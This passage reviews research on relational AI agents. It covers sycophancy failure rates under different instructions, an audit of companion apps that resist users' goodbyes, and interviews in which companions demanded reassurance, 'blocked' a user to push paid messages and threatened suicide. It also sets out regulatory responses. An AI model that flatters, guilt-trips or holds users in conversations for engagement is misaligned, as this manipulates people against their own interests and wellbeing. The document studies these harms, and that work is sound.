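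With ordinary instructions, the eight models failed 26% to 64% of the sycophancy scenarios. Seven of them failed no more than 5.5% of the scenarios about feelings. The eighth, Grok 4.6, was the least sycophantic but failed 26% of the scenarios about feelings. The researchers then told the models to put accuracy first. They also tried instructions asking four of the models for both firmness and proportionate warmth.

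| Model and instructions | Sycophancy failures | Failures in handling feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, firm and warm | 24.9% | At most 1.8% |
| GPT-6-Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6-Astra, firm and warm | 8.2% | At most 0.9% |

The combined instructions removed more than half of the sycophancy in these two models without making them colder. This is the best evidence that a model can be both kinder and more reliable than it is by default. But Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the instructions against their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere. The failure rates are also higher than in everyday use, because the scenarios apply deliberate pressure and, when a DeepSeek model failed only one of two candidate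 scenarios, the researchers kept that one.

About 94% of the sycophancy failures that the judge cited came after the model's first reply. A single-question test would miss most of them. Even this test ends after five user messages, so it does not show how a relational agent behaves after months of conversation with someone who wants it to agree.

Sycophancy has also caused problems outside the laboratory. OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o's personality over concerns that it had made the model more sycophantic.

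### "Before you go"

An agent can also answer accurately and still put its maker's interests first. Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what such apps do when a user says goodbye.

Researchers held 200 conversations with each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of them classified the replies. PolyBuzz tried to keep the user from leaving in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The overall rate was 31% across all six apps and 37%, the paper's headline figure, without Flourish.

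The audit shows that these replies are common, but not that anyone designed them to keep users. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with popular characters shown on screen, and on Character.AI, users create the characters. A jealous boyfriend character written by a user may beg people to stay without any instruction from the company. Flourish's result does show that an app can let people leave without such replies.

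To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a plain farewell or one of five tactics from the audit. In another experiment, which used a more neutral plain farewell, 1,137 people read one of these replies, imagined that it came from an app they used, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

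| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain farewell | 16 s | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 s | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 63 s | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaining that the user had not answered | 55 s | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 s | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 s | 0.9 | 70 |

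All five tactics kept people longer. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages people wrote in reply to the tactics. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of it. Among 250 people who wrote again after one of the tactics, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite. One person who had already said goodbye told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too".

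Some of the extra time comes from ordinary politeness. When someone says they have one more thing to tell you, you usually ask what it is and stay for the answer. The effect was no larger after a 15-minute conversation than after a 5-minute one, so the tactic does not depend on a bond. De Freitas and colleagues did not test people who had used a companion for months, for whom guilt might matter more.

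Most troubling, the tactic that kept people longest did not make them want to quit the app, though they rated it more manipulative than a plain farewell. Customers may punish a company whose companion is needy or threatening, but they give it little reason to drop the most effective tactic.

### Companions that resist a breakup

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people, aged 18 to 26 and from seven countries, who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. These participants had much more at stake than people in a 15-minute chat. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chat histories.

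Several companions pressed for more commitment or reassurance. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved it. When a man who used ChatGPT as a companion wrote that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another user's companion became possessive and criticized what she wore to a party. When she tried to end the relationship, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship.

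The clearest link with money came from the woman whose companion had praised her for retreating. When they argued, the companion would "block" her. Winning it back used up her daily free messages, and then she had to pay.

Chen and Hiniker call such behaviours "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which they define as interface features that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. The definition fits the paid arguments well but the suicide threat less clearly, because another user had created that companion from a fictional character with a mental illness. The researchers saw what the companions wrote but not the instructions behind it, so they could not always tell whether a behaviour came from the company's design or the character's role.

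The sample was small, some participants had already posted publicly about their relationships, and all of them chose which excerpts to share. The study therefore shows that these things happen but doesn't measure how often. It also recorded benefits. One man felt understood by a companion that claimed to be autistic like him, and thought the help with his mental health was worth $40. Another companion encouraged a lonely user to go out and meet people, though it added that it would always be there for her.

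Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University want to detect harmful relationships with chatbots earlier. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, reports that they are reading court documents from cases of alleged harm to learn how these relationships went wrong. They are also simulating conversations between chatbots and artificial users, which could let developers test a system without exposing real people to it. Possible interventions include warning the user or changing how the chatbot responds.

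The project, described in November 2026, has not yet produced results. Most conversations with chatbots are private, so court cases are a useful source, but they describe only relationships that ended in a lawsuit. A warning system based on these cases might flag many harmless relationships that began the same way. The simulations can include ordinary users but may not show how a real person's attachment grows.

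### Four positions on relational agents

Bickmore and Picard defended relational agents as a way to help people reach their own goals, such as better health or education. They accepted that agents might replace human relationships, but thought that agents could also support them. An endlessly patient agent could help autistic people practise conversation, and one that knew its user had setbacks at work could contact a close friend to arrange an outing. They answered the worry that agents only pretend to care by quoting a FitTrack user who did not know whether Laura had feelings but said "it worked for me and I'm happy."

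This defence depends on the relationship doing some good. In their own trial, people liked the friendly Laura more than the businesslike one, but the friendly version did not get them to exercise more. The argument is strongest for an agent with a stated purpose, because someone using an exercise coach can check whether they are exercising. It is harder to apply to a companion that offers only company.

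Bickmore and Picard also foresaw that marketers could exploit trusted agents, and that people who relied on agents for their beliefs and values would be open to manipulation. They saw educating users about what agents can do as an important safeguard. The goodbye experiments suggest that this safeguard is limited, since people stayed to hear "one more thing" from what they knew was a chatbot.

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, objects that simulated care is not care. If nothing in the machine feels concern, "I care about you" is untrue, even if it makes someone feel better. Bickmore and Picard respond with Turkle's own 1995 observation that people seem comfortable with machines that only appear to have emotions. That comfort is reasonable if people know the emotions are only an appearance. One man in the romance study said that he and his companion both understood she was virtual, but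 he was still deeply moved when she said she wished she could cook for him.

But not everyone is so clear about it. The woman with the argumentative companion asked whether it would find her if it came into the real world. It said it would, and she concluded that it "probably really did love me". Another companion told its user that its existence was "simply the truth". Turkle's objection is strong against agents that make such claims, but weaker against one that describes a user's situation accurately and claims no feelings.

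Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, accept that people will form relationships with AI and ask how the AI should behave within them. Developers usually try to align a model with what users want, but in a lasting relationship the model also changes what users want. Someone who talks to a companion every night may come to prefer it to going out, and a model that satisfies this preference will strengthen it. Kirk and colleagues therefore want AI to support people's basic psychological needs, which involves balancing immediate against long-term wellbeing, protecting autonomy, and managing AI companionship so that people don't lose their human bonds.

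*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) explains why ordinary training tends to miss this target. Ratings and usage immediately reflect the comfort of a conversation, but they hardly reflect its effect on someone's relationships over the years. The month-long British experiment with warm and cold models fits this account, since participants' mood improved after conversations but their emotional health did not.

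It is hard to decide what a user's long-term interests are. If the developer decides, the model may keep urging someone who is happy alone to make friends, and the developer also profits from some answers more than others. Users could decide for themselves, but the companion may already have shaped their answers. Asking them what they want before the relationship begins would avoid some of that influence, but people also change for good reasons. Measurement is also a problem, because average effects as small as those in the British experiment give developers very little signal to train on.

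Some evidence supports the simpler position that agents should not build relationships at all. Cold training did not make models less accurate in the Oxford experiment, and the dependency pattern was less common with cold models in the British one. If warmth brings risks and no lasting benefit, agents might as well do without it.

One reply is that people form relationships even with agents that were not designed for them. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), another paper on young adults' relationships with AI, counted romances with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini for this reason. According to Lindahl, many people who start using such tools for practical tasks turn to them for emotional support within days. Even an agent that refuses to build a relationship will have to respond when users confide in it.

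Coldness also has drawbacks. When Pulipaka and colleagues told models to put accuracy first, several ignored or distorted what users had said about their feelings. A person who hints at despair for the first time and gets such a reply may not bring it up again. Objections to relationship-building are more convincing when they are limited to particular behaviours, such as declarations of love, than when they extend to all warmth.

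Chen and Hiniker take roughly this middle position. They advise developers to let users end a relationship without resistance, to match the user's level of intimacy instead of always raising it, and to copy the habits of healthy human relationships, such as leaving each other space. Matching would not prevent every problem, because a lonely user may set a very high level of intimacy.

### What developers and governments have asked for

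Developers' published aims have encouraged warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues cite OpenAI's behaviour specification of February 2025, under which its models should be "empathetic" and "engaging", and a 2024 description of Claude's character in which Anthropic refers to a "warm relationship" with users. "Engaging" can mean either pleasant to talk to or hard to leave. The goodbye experiments show that these can differ, since people who stayed longer to hear "one more thing" did not expect to enjoy the conversation more.

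Some governments have begun to regulate people's relationships with AI. China's July 2026 ban covers services that induce emotional dependence, whereas Italy's 2023 order against Replika relied on data protection law. In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) compared seven frameworks for governing AI. China's ban is an exception to their claim that no regulatory instrument distinguishes lasting bonds with AI from the use of a tool. They propose that developers assess a system's effects on relationships as well as its technical risks.

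Regulators have also dealt with older products that profit from people's wish for company. Chen and Hiniker describe a US Federal Trade Commission order against the dating company Match Group, which had used notices such as "someone likes you" to bring people back or sell them subscriptions. The order restricts deceptive advertising and requires clearer disclosures and easier cancellation. In Britain, the Online Fraud Charter of 2023 asks platforms to warn users when a message from an unknown account may be part of a romance scam.

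Those measures deal with false advertising and fraud by outsiders. A companion that responds to a user's goodbye by saying it has one more thing to tell them may be doing neither. Easier cancellation would help users who have decided to quit an app, but not those who only want to end a conversation for the night.
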